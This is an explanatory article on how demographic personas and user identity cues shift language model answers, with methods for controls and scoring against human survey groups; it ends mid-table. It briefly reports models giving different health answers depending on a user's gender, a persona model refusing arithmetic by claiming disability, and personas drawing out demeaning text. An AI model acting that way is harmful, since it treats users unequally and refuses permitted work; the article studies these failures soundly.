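# How demographic attributes of simulated personas change the outputs and alignment scores of language models

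## What a demographic persona is and what an alignment score measures

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most people use one as a chatbot. Users can tell it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman, a 70-year-old or a Nigerian, and this often changes its answers. Researchers study these changes because they would like to use models in place of people in surveys and similar work, and because the changed answers may reflect stereotypes more than what the group thinks.

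In one example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, to rate how offensive a Reddit comment was, from A ("not offensive at all") to E ("very offensive"). The commenter swears, hopes that some new laws will be overturned, and complains about men who tell women what to do with their bodies. The model rated the comment once with no further instruction, once with a line saying that the rater was a man, and once with a line saying that the rater was a woman. The table shows the probability the model gave each rating and, below that, the share of human raters who chose it.

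| Rater | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no profile | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Model, man profile | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Model, woman profile | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Four men | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Without a profile, the model leaned towards D, a fairly severe rating. The man profile moved it to B, and the woman profile moved it almost entirely to A. Of the four women who read the comment, two found it harmless, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the top. Eight people are far too few to show how men and women in general see the comment. But the case shows that one line of text can move an answer a long way, and that the model can settle almost entirely on one answer when the people it imitates are split.

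### How a model receives a persona

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. Many chat models separate the user's message from a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the builder of an application writes and the user usually never sees. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, and it can go in either place. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) put "You are a", followed by the persona, in the system prompt if a model had one, because earlier work had found that models follow instructions there more reliably. For the other models, they put it at the top of the prompt. Occhipinti and colleagues placed a "Your Profile" line above the question. Some of their profiles state a single attribute, such as race, and others are intersectional, combining two or more, such as race and gender.

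The unconditioned model is the same model given the same question without a persona. It is the natural baseline, but not a neutral one. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models have a default "Assistant" character that corresponds to a direction in their internal activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer), and deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can move a model away from it. Because a persona prompt replaces one character with another, many experiments add a control persona with no demographic content, such as "a person", to measure how much adding any persona changes the answer.

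At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can end the prompt just before the answer letter, read off the probabilities of A to E, and rescale them to add up to one. This gives a distribution of answers from a single pass, which the researcher can compare with the distribution in a human group. In the tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, the five letters held at least 96.7 per cent of the probability in every model, so rescaling changed the probabilities little. Researchers can also let the model write its answer and ask the question several times. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) collected three written answers to each prompt because written answers are what users see. The two methods can disagree, so a score from one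 may not hold for the other.

Results also depend on which version of a model a study uses. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model, such as a public chatbot, has had further training to follow instructions. This training tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers. Occhipinti and colleagues measured the spread of answers in 23 open-weight models on a scale from 0, where one option has all the probability, to 1, where all five options are equally likely. Base models averaged 0.919 and instruction-tuned models 0.274. The near-certainty of the woman profile is thus an example of a general problem with instruction-tuned models, which makes it hard for them to imitate a group whose members disagree.

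### The model's persona and the user's identity

Researchers use the word "persona" in two ways. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user. The prompt "You are a 70-year-old woman" instructs the model to imitate such a person. "I am a 70-year-old woman" is a user identity cue, which describes the person asking, and the model should still answer as itself. A first name or the style of earlier messages can also be a subtler cue, since either may hint at the user's age, gender or ethnicity.

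Weeber and colleagues show how these cues can change a model's answer to a yes-or-no health question. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, answered "yes" when the prompt contained no information about the user. When the prompt described the user as male or female, the answer became "no", but for a non-binary user it stayed "yes". When the user stated a gender in the first person, the answer was "no" for all three. When names were the cue, only male names got a "yes", and when earlier conversations were the cue, all three genders did. Doctors had checked the medical questions in the collection this one came from to make sure that the right answer did not depend on who was asking, so whichever answer is correct, the model gave some users the wrong one. In the first-person version, adding the sentence changed the answer, but the gender stated in it made no difference.

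OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* examines how names affect its chatbot. It deals with first-person fairness, meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot. The research paper behind it, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, covers six models and 66 kinds of task, with names that suggest two genders and four races. OpenAI contrasts first-person fairness with third-person fairness, which concerns people whom an institution assesses with the help of a model, such as job applicants. In that case, the identity belongs to someone described in the text, who may never use the model.

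Experiments in which a model adopts a persona show what it writes when it imitates someone, but not how it treats a user who belongs to the same group. A chatbot could give every user equally good advice and still produce a caricature when asked to speak as one of them, and the reverse is also possible. Papers often cite studies of adopted personas alongside studies of user identity as if both measured the same thing. For example, *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) discusses the safety of personalized models and cites as evidence a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT played assigned characters.

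### What people use personas for

The best-known use is the synthetic respondent, a model that answers a survey in place of a person. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* that researchers already use synthetic respondents to pilot surveys, replicate experiments and populate social simulations. In consumer research, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), proponents offer "silicon samples" as a cheap pool of respondents. The personas can be detailed. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) based theirs on real World Values Survey participants, 303 in Egypt and 303 in the United States, and told the model each participant's region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

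Developers also use models to rate how polite, toxic or offensive a piece of writing is, because human raters cost money. Human raters disagree partly along demographic lines, so a persona looks like a way to get the judgment of a group that is missing from the pool of raters. The Reddit comment above is an example of this use.

Role-playing characters are a consumer product. *When Personas Become Harmful* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2026) names Character.AI and Replika as platforms that have personas as a core feature, and video games use personas for the characters a player meets. Personas are also given to agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. In the social simulations that Tseng and colleagues survey, the prompt gives each agent a name, an age and a set of traits, and the agents interact in a small artificial world. *PersonaEval* (2026) describes agents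 with personas that replace human users in trials of surveys, chatbots and websites.

PersonaChat, a 2018 collection of short written profiles, was used to give chatbots a consistent character. In 2021, Sheng and colleagues examined the social biases that personas bring into dialogue systems. Argyle, Busby and colleagues proposed simulated survey samples in *Out of One, Many* (2022). In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues tested the toxicity of ChatGPT under assigned personas, and Gupta and colleagues tested how personas affect reasoning.

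Whether a changed answer counts as a success depends on the question. An opinion survey has no correct answers, and a synthetic respondent that gave the same replies in every persona would be useless. A persona should not change the answer to a sum, however. Luz de Araujo and Roth repeat an example from Gupta and colleagues in which a model with the persona of a physically disabled person apologised and said that it was therefore unable to do mathematical calculations. Disability has no bearing on arithmetic, so the persona caused an error. The same distinction applies to cues about a user's identity. A user may welcome recommendations that suit their age, but the health question above should have had the same answer for every user.

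Even in opinion research, a persona should change a model's answers only as much as the real groups differ. If men and women rate a comment alike, giving the model a male or female persona should not change its rating. Zhou and colleagues compared earlier and later training stages of the same models, mainly open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, against human survey data. They found that choosing the version that reacted more strongly to personas could worsen the fit to that data.

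### Two meanings of alignment

Two research communities use "alignment score" for different measurements. In work on surveys and text ratings, it means agreement with people. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) explicitly measures how far a model's ratings reflect those of the annotators whose attributes the prompt names, and leaves aside which groups a model ought to represent. AlKhamissi and colleagues measure "cultural alignment" as agreement between the model's answer in a persona and the answer of the actual Egyptian or American whose details the persona copies. An agreement measure is a group agreement score when it compares the model's answers with those of a human group.

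Occhipinti and colleagues use a score from 0 to 1 based on the Earth Mover's Distance, the amount of probability one must move to turn one distribution into the other, weighted by how far it moves. For the Reddit comment, the man profile scores 0.91 against the four men and the woman profile 0.67 against the four women. To interpret these scores, one needs to know how the model scores without a profile, which is about 0.76 against the men and 0.64 against the women. The conditioning effect is the change in score from adding the persona while keeping the human group the same. Here the score rises by about 0.15 for the men and by only 0.03 or 0.04 for the women, although the woman profile moved the model's answer much further.

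In AI safety, alignment usually means that a model behaves as its developers intend, which includes avoiding toxic text and declining dangerous requests. A safety score measures this behavior, often as the rate of refusals or harmful replies, and does not require comparing the model with any human group. Whether a higher refusal rate is better can depend on the prompts, since a model should refuse to help with a crime but should not refuse to do arithmetic.

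One persona can move a model's agreement and safety scores in opposite directions. Suppose a survey finds a group of respondents hostile to some minority. A model that expresses this hostility when given their persona will match their answers more closely but produce more harmful text. If it refuses, it will keep its safety score but match their answers less closely. Shen and colleagues describe how the same conflict can start from a milder view. A persona with traditional religious convictions argues against same-sex marriage, which is a legitimate position, but the text then slides into language that demeans gay people.

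Shen and colleagues also measured this conflict by having automated judges score answers from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the persona and for harmfulness. When Llama 3.1 8B received a persona, its faithfulness rose from 0.142 to 0.789 and its harmfulness from 0.051 to 0.574. Both scores also rose for the other four models tested. The size of these increases is little evidence about everyday personas, because the researchers had rewritten theirs step by step until they drew out harmful replies. The personas also describe values rather than demographic groups, and faithfulness to a description is not the same as agreement with real people.

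Choi and colleagues fitted an older model, Llama 2 7B (2023), to 154 profiles of personal values, 140 of which belonged to actual respondents in the European Social Survey. They did this in two ways, by further training and by describing the values in the prompt. Further training matched the profiles more closely, with an average error of 0.076 against 0.108, but it also made the model more toxic. On prompts that invite toxic text, the probability of a toxic reply was 30.9 per cent after further training, 17.7 per cent with the values described in the prompt, and 17.0 per cent for the original model. Describing the values in the prompt, the method closest to a persona prompt, therefore barely increased toxicity on this test. On a second test, which counts negative statements about demographic groups, it raised the rate from 7.6 to 16.3 per cent. Choi and colleagues had picked the 140 respondents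 for their resemblance to one of fourteen extreme profiles, so these figures describe people with unusually lopsided values better than they describe a typical European.

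## Writing the persona prompts and the controls

The simplest test of a demographic persona uses prompts that differ only in the value of one attribute. For example, a researcher could test whether gender changes a model's answer to the question of whether a city should lower the speed limit on residential streets. Every prompt contains the same question, with A for yes and B for no, and only the line above the question changes. The table shows these prompts with made-up probabilities.

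| Version | Line above the question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | (none) | 0.60 |
| Control persona | You are a person who lives in the U.S. | 0.70 |
| Woman | You are a woman who lives in the U.S. | 0.75 |
| Man | You are a man who lives in the U.S. | 0.65 |

The woman persona raises support by 15 points over the unconditioned model. The control persona, which doesn't mention gender, raises it by 10 points, so only 5 of the 15 points come from the word "woman". The man persona raises support by 5 points, which puts it 5 points below the control. The effect of gender is the 10-point gap between the woman and man personas.

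Zhou and colleagues compare pairs of prompts in this way for 57 attributes, and measure the gap in log odds. The log odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other answer, so the effect is:

ln(P(yes | woman) / P(no | woman)) − ln(P(yes | man) / P(no | man))

In the example this is ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.48. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is much larger on this scale than a rise from 0.50 to 0.51. This makes the scale useful for instruction-tuned models, whose near-certain answers leave little room for change in percentage points.

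### Which attributes, and how many

The available human data often limit which attributes a researcher can use. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, wrote prompts for 15 groups by crossing five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. They could compare only eight of these groups with survey answers, because the survey data had no nonbinary or Middle Eastern category. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, used gender, race, age, education and political affiliation, but only two of their seven datasets recorded these attributes for their raters. For the other five, they used profiles from a different set of raters, so those tests cannot show whether a model matches the people in the profiles.

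A persona with a single attribute makes it clear what caused a change, but leaves the rest of the person unspecified. Combining attributes describes the person more fully but multiplies the number of prompts. Weeber and colleagues used ten single-attribute personas (three genders, four races or ethnicities and three age groups). Combining gender, race or ethnicity, and age in each persona would have produced 36, which they ruled out because it would have taken too much computing.

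Longer profiles tend to change more answers. In 63 per cent of the experiments by Beck and colleagues, all five attributes together changed more predictions than any one of them alone. However, the number of changed predictions had no significant relationship with the improvement in accuracy. Extra detail can even increase error. In a simulation of online advertising, *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) reports an average error of 24.9 with a basic persona, 26.1 after adding personality and the date and time, and 37.7 after adding occupation as well. By contrast, *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) used simulated shoppers to predict which version of a web page would do better, and reports an accuracy on subscriptions of 0.80 with behavioral profiles but only 0.30 when the same profiles were cut down to demographics. Whether the attributes are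 relevant to the question seems to matter more than how many there are.

Long profiles can also give away the answer. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives each synthetic respondent 31 attributes copied from one real survey participant, including 21 personal values. The profile leaves out the questions the model has to answer. It also contains no text written by a model, since such text might make the person more consistent than the real participant, which could bias the experiment's measure of how predictable the answers are.

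A new attribute can also contradict the existing ones. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), the baseline persona is a cautious user described in five short clauses, two of which already express an attitude to risk. The experiment therefore adds its test clause once to the full description and once to a version without those two clauses.

### How the wording changes the result

Beck and colleagues showed in 2023 how much the wording of a persona prompt can affect a model's predictions. They tested 17 models, including InstructGPT and Flan-T5, on texts that people had rated for toxicity, hate speech, stance or sentiment. The usual prompt asked how a person with a certain profile would rate the text. For the two best models, they also tried a paraphrase of the instruction and a bare version that contained only the profile and the text. Depending on the model and dataset, the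 paraphrase changed 2 to 35 per cent of the predictions and the bare version changed 8 to 95 per cent. Rewording prompts that had no profile changed similar shares, so much of this instability is not caused by personas, but it still affects any persona experiment that relies on one wording.

Newer models have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues looked for patterns in how persona effects change from one prompt to another, using small open models such as OLMo 3 and Qwen3. When they reworded the prompts, the earlier patterns predicted the answers less well than patterns fitted to the new wording, in all six models where they made this comparison. Changing only the examples in the prompt often weakened the predictions less.

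Lutz and colleagues sampled 47 earlier papers and found 30 with prompts that told the model directly to be someone, 14 that described someone in the third person and 4 that used an interview. They then compared nine formats, which combined each of these three ways of adopting a role with each of three ways of signalling an identity.

Lutz and colleagues used three formats for persona prompts. The direct format is "You are a Hispanic woman." The third-person format is "Think of a Hispanic woman", followed by a question about how she would answer. The interview format contains a short interview in which the interviewee has already stated her gender and ethnicity, and the model supplies her next answer. Each format can signal the identity explicitly, as in these examples, with a name such as "Ms. Garcia", or with a structured description that resembles a survey record, such as "a person of race/ethnicity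 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'". They wrote every format in two phrasings to check that the results did not depend on incidental wording.

The experiments used five instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, and the 32B and 7B versions of OLMo 2, a fully open-source model. For the two open tasks, the models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, with 100 texts for each combination of group, format and phrasing. The closed task consisted of 100 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization.

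### Which formats did best

For the open tasks, Lutz and colleagues counted marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in a reference group's. The reference groups were White personas for race and male personas for gender. The most frequent marked words included "strength" and "resilience" for Black women and "faith" and "hospitality" for Middle Eastern men. For nonbinary personas, they included "identity" and "gender" in every ethnic group.

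They also measured semantic diversity, the average distance between a group's texts after another model converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning. A low value means that the texts resemble one another. Nonbinary personas generally had the most marked words and the lowest diversity, while male personas did best on both measures. Among the ethnic groups, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas did worst.

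Names and interviews produced the fewest marked words in all five models. Names lowered the count by 4.5 to 18.9 words compared with explicit labels, depending on the model, and interviews lowered it by 3.5 to 15.3 compared with the direct format. Switching between the two phrasings changed the count by less than two words. Names also significantly raised semantic diversity in every model, and interviews did so in three.

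Every prompt was in English, but the models sometimes replied in another language. Across all models and formats, 10.5 per cent of the self-descriptions by Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for any other ethnic group. Most of these came from prompts with explicit labels. When the prompt asked OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8 per cent of the self-descriptions were in another language, but almost none were when the prompt used a Hispanic surname instead. Interviews removed the problem in most models, though Llama 3.1 8B still switched languages in 12.6 per cent of cases when the interview stated the identity explicitly.

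On the survey questions, Lutz and colleagues measured opinion distance, the average Earth Mover's Distance between the model's answers and those of the real group, where lower is better. OLMo 2 7B did best, with a distance of 0.12 in interviews with an explicit or structured identity and 0.14 in the other seven formats, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The interview format significantly improved results in four of the five models. Names, which had helped a lot in the open tasks, did no significant harm in four models but brought no clear gain. Across models, the distance was smallest for Black personas and largest for White ones.

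The choice of model mattered more than the format here. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did no better than random answers for most formats and groups. In 88 per cent of cases, Llama 3.3 70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999, and no real group is close to that unanimous. It was still good at picking the option that most people in a group had chosen, but it failed to reproduce the spread of the group's answers.

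The results on the open tasks have two limits. Lutz and colleagues assume that race and gender alone should not determine how people describe themselves, and they did not compare the generated texts with any written by real people. The experiment can therefore show that a format with fewer marked words produces less stereotyped text, but not whether that text is closer to what members of the group would write. Lutz and colleagues also removed every response in which a model refused the role or answered as an AI assistant. Gemma 3 27B did this in up to 100 per cent of responses for some combinations, especially in interviews and with nonbinary personas, so its good results in the interview format leave out many failures.

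### When the cue describes the user

In all of these formats, the model imitates someone. Weeber and colleagues instead tested six cues to the user's identity. Two were names and two were explicit statements, placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The other two were sets of earlier conversations, one from real people and one generated by a model. The seven models, all from 2024 and early 2025, were GPT-4o mini and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

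The models had four tasks: giving short answers to requests for advice, judging whether medical claims were true, deciding whether the writer of a Reddit post was at fault in a quarrel, and writing texts about political issues. The requests for advice covered health, law, government benefits, salaries and politics. The experiment produced about 10.5 million answers.

Results correlate at between 0.91 and 0.96 from one cue to another, probably because the question largely determines the answer. But a study of bias looks for the much smaller differences between groups, and these depended heavily on the cue. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a task or topic with gender, race or age. They found significant differences between groups in one combination when the cue was a name in the system prompt, and in 20 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message. A researcher's choice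 between these cues would therefore determine whether they concluded that these models treat groups almost alike.

Real conversations, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most natural cue, gave significant differences in nine combinations. Any other cue led to exactly the same differences in only two of the nine. The choice of cue could also reverse the direction of a difference. Earlier conversations often led to lower scores for White users and higher scores for Black users, but explicit statements had the opposite effect in the Reddit and political writing tasks. Older users received salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age.

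In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a more recent model, GPT-5.2, as well as in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and legal questions, whose answers should not depend on the user's race or gender. Their cues were names, explicit labels, earlier conversations and, for race, dialect. The type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. The changes in the answers had a correlation of about 0.66 when two different cues signalled the same race, and about 0.98 when the same cue signalled Black users in some prompts and White users in others.

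In eight of the nine combinations of model and task they examined, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results about which race did better, and the same was true of gender. A test with only one cue would have shown a difference in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

### What else a cue conveys

A cue can fail to convey the identity. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. With explicit labels, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 recognized Black users more than 99 per cent of the time. With names, the rate was at most 35.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 11.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. With earlier conversations, it was below 2 per cent for every model. When tests with names show no bias, as in most of those by Weeber and colleagues, it is possibly because the model did not connect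 the name with a group.

A cue can also change the answer without conveying the identity. OLMo 2 7B never identified a user as Black from African American Vernacular English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. Dialect alters the grammar and vocabulary of the request itself, and Tonneau and colleagues found that a prompt's reading difficulty helped predict the answer in all nine combinations of model and task.

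| Cue | What else it may convey | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A stereotype; a wish for tailored advice; a reason for a guarded answer | The identity is clear, and one value can change at a time |
| Structured label | The setting of a survey or database | It matches the way human data record people |
| Name | Social class, ethnicity, age, nationality | Chatbots often have it, and it led to less stereotyped text |
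| Dialect | Region, formality, simpler sentences | Some users really write this way |
| Earlier conversation | Topic, length, difficulty of the language | It comes closest to ordinary use |

Names are the hardest of these to interpret. Lutz and colleagues chose surnames common among Black Americans, but one model responded to one of them with "Mr. Jeanbaptiste, a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris". Weeber and colleagues tried to limit such side effects by choosing first names that belong to the intended group at least 90 per cent of the time and holding the other two attributes constant. To test gender, for example, they compared names typical of the same ethnicity and age group. This method does not control for class. It also cannot produce a nonbinary name, so they used unisex names, though many men and women have these too.

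Explicit labels, by contrast, may exaggerate the differences that ordinary users would see. Few people state their race before asking about their salary, and Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat such a statement as a request to take race into account. This matters less for synthetic respondents, because the researcher wants their answers to depend on the label. Given the results of Lutz and colleagues, an interview with explicit or structured labels is a reasonable starting point for a simulated survey. Names and real conversations are more realistic for testing how a chatbot treats its users, but there is strong evidence against relying on either alone.

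### Choosing the controls

A comparison with the unconditioned model works only if the prompts are otherwise the same. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) compares answers to news headlines with and without a persona. It treats the comparison as approximate because the answers without a persona came from 1,000 headlines per condition and the answers with a persona came from 300, and because the persona prompts lacked an instruction about emotion that the other prompts had. The number of answers should also match. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the question without a persona as many times as the survey had participants.

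A control persona measures the effect of having any persona at all, which can be large. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested models on the culture of the Igbo, a people of southeastern Nigeria, using ten demographic personas. All ten raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by between 8.1 and 12.8 percentage points, and lowered another model's by five or six points. A researcher who had tried only one persona could easily have attributed the gain or loss to that persona's demographic identity.

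Control personas have no standard wording. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, used "Human" and "Average Human". In ChatGPT-3.5, they found no significant difference between "Human" and no persona, and treated the two as equivalent. This equivalence may not hold in other experiments. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, a single generic shopper persona had an accuracy of 0.40 on subscriptions, compared with 0.65 for the model without a persona.

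Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) compared other personas in *CoMPosT* against a default of "person" or "user". They warn that neither word is neutral, since English speakers often use "person" as if it meant "man". In the speed-limit example, this could place the control closer to the man persona and make the woman persona look unusual. It would not change the direct comparison between the man and the woman, so that comparison is worth reporting alongside those with the control.

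Some experiments add personas with attributes that should make no difference. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) includes neutral "distractor" personas as well as prompts with no persona. *Principled Personas* (2025) gives the example of a persona named Gustavo, whose name should not affect the answer to a mathematics problem, and measures the worst result among such irrelevant personas. If irrelevant personas change the answers as much as demographic ones do, the experiment has not shown an effect of demographics. Some of the tests in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* instead replace the persona with a sentence that describes no one: "No specific user preference information is provided".

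It is also worth checking that the model has taken up the persona. Gupta and colleagues tried ten instructions and kept three that let the model correctly answer questions about the attributes in its profile. They ran each one three times and averaged the nine results. Averaging reduces the influence of any one phrasing, but it can hide disagreement between cues. If names favor one group and explicit labels favor another, the average may show no difference, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately, together with the range.

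## Scoring persona answers against human groups

To compute a group agreement score, researchers treat a model's probabilities as predictions about a group. If a model with a woman persona gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, they count this as a prediction that 70 per cent of women would say yes.

### Getting a distribution from the model

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew surveys to nine models of the time, and many later studies follow their procedure. It is the one described in the first section: the researcher reads off the probabilities of the answer letters and rescales them. If l_k is the logarithm of the probability of option k out of K options, the rescaled probability is:

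p_k = exp(l_k) / (exp(l_1) + exp(l_2) + … + exp(l_K))

Santurkar and colleagues left the option "Refused" out of this sum because it does not fall on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all". They separately compared the refusal rates of models and people.

Companies do not always provide token probabilities. OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025, *Survey Response Generation*), so an answer letter can be missing. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) could not get usable probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning turned on, so they had to rely on written answers.

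To score written answers, a researcher asks the same question many times and counts the replies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses 500 replies per question at a temperature of 0.9 (a setting that controls how random the word choice is) and discards replies that match none of the options. If the true split is even, 500 replies give the share to within about 4 percentage points, and 100 replies to within about 10. Researchers should report the number of discarded replies for each persona, because some personas may trigger more refusals than others.

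A third method is to ask the model to state a probability for every option, which can change the score a great deal. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distribution, where 0 means identical, was 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 with stated probabilities. The model and the respondents were the same, so scores from different methods are not comparable. Stating probabilities also tests what a model can report about a group, which is not quite the same as answering like one of its members.

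### When token probabilities and written answers disagree

A model's first token does not always indicate its answer, because the response may begin with a phrase such as "My answer is". Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting an answer, using ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and political surveys from the United States and Germany. The distributions that models stated matched subgroups well in all four surveys, while token probabilities often did worse. For the 2017 German election, the average error was about 0.22 lower with stated distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 2016 American election, the difference was not significant.

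Token probabilities were also less stable. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options and swapped full answers for letters, then measured how often the model chose the same answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they had to write one of the valid options in a fixed format.

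Researchers can check token probabilities by collecting written answers to some of the questions and measuring the distance between the two resulting distributions. Lutz and colleagues did this for OLMo 2 7B with 100 written answers per question and found an average distance of 0.034, well below the 0.12 to 0.14 between the model and the human groups. Token probabilities were therefore good enough for that model and those questions. Occhipinti and colleagues made sure that nearly all the probability fell on the five answer letters, but did not compare the probabilities with written answers.

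A model's bias towards certain answer letters can distort either method. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and found that all had a substantial bias involving the letter A. To correct for this, ask each question with the options in different orders and average the results. An ordered scale only makes sense forwards or backwards, so two versions are enough. If the survey itself shuffled the options for its participants, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) recommends shuffling them in the same way for the model.

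### Getting a distribution from the human group

The human share for an option is the number of group members who chose it divided by the number who answered. Many surveys also give each participant a weight, which corrects for groups that are over- or under-represented in the sample. The share is then:

q_k = (total weight of the members who chose option k) / (total weight of all members who answered)

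Survey weights may make little difference. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports that weighting changed the distributions of human answers in its two surveys by at most 0.0003, far less than the distance between people and models.

A researcher can give the model one persona for the whole group, such as "a woman", or one for each real participant. Ahnert and colleagues used one per participant and averaged the predictions within each group, such as all the women or all the residents of a state. The spread of a group's predicted answers can then come from differences between its members as well as from the model's uncertainty about each one.

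### Comparing the two distributions

Most opinion and rating scales are ordered, so a good score should count a near miss as a smaller error than a distant one. The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), also called the Wasserstein distance, does this. For K ordered options it is:

EMD(p, q) = |P_1 − Q_1| + |P_2 − Q_2| + … + |P_(K−1) − Q_(K−1)|

Here P_k is the model's total probability for the first k options and Q_k is the group's total share for the same options. Each gap is the amount of probability that must cross from option k to option k + 1, or back, to make the distributions equal. The largest possible distance is K − 1, when the model and the group are certain of opposite ends of the scale. Dividing by this maximum gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

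s(p, q) = 1 − EMD(p, q) / (K − 1)

On a five-point scale, a difference of 0.01 in the score equals moving 4 per cent of the probability by one step.

If p is the model's prediction with the persona and p_0 its prediction without one, the conditioning effect is:

Δs = s(p, q) − s(p_0, q)

A positive effect means the persona moved the model's answers closer to the group's. The two scores are comparable only if they use the same human group, because some groups are easier to match than others, whatever the prompt.

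Another common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of q_k × ln(q_k / p_k) over all options. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) defines total variation distance as half the sum of the absolute differences |p_k − q_k|. Neither measure takes the order of the options into account. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group in which everyone answers "A great deal". One model puts all its probability on "A fair amount" and another puts all of it on "Not at all". Both have a total variation distance of 1 and an infinite KL divergence, but on a four-point scale, s is 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second.

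KL divergence becomes infinite whenever the model assigns zero probability to an answer that at least one person chose. Total variation is the better choice when the options have no order, and Ahnert and colleagues use it for votes. Earth mover's distance (EMD) treats every step on the scale as equal, although people may see a bigger difference between "not offensive at all" and the next option than between that option and the one after it.

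Comparing mean ratings is simpler, but it discards the disagreement within a group. With the options A to E numbered 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the four men and four women who rated the Reddit comment from the first section both have a mean of 0.375, although the women's answers were far more divided. A model that gave A a probability of 0.625 and E a probability of 0.375 would also match the men's mean, even though none of the men chose A or E.

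### The Reddit comment, step by step

The table shows running totals, from left to right, of the shares and probabilities for Llama 3.1 70B and the eight people. It omits the last option because every total reaches 1 there.

| Total up to option | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model, man profile | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
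| Four women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model, woman profile | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

For the man profile, the gaps add up to an EMD of 0.35, so s = 1 − 0.35/4, or about 0.91. For the woman profile, the EMD is 1.30 and s is 0.675, which Occhipinti and colleagues give as 0.67. Without a profile, the EMD is 0.97 against the men and 1.45 against the women, so the conditioning effect is about +0.15 for the man profile and +0.04 for the woman profile.

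Both effects are positive, which suggests that each profile had its intended effect. Scoring every prediction against both groups helps, as does adding two predictions that need no language model. One gives all five options equal probability, and the other uses the pooled answers of all eight raters.

| Prediction | Score against the men | Score against the women |
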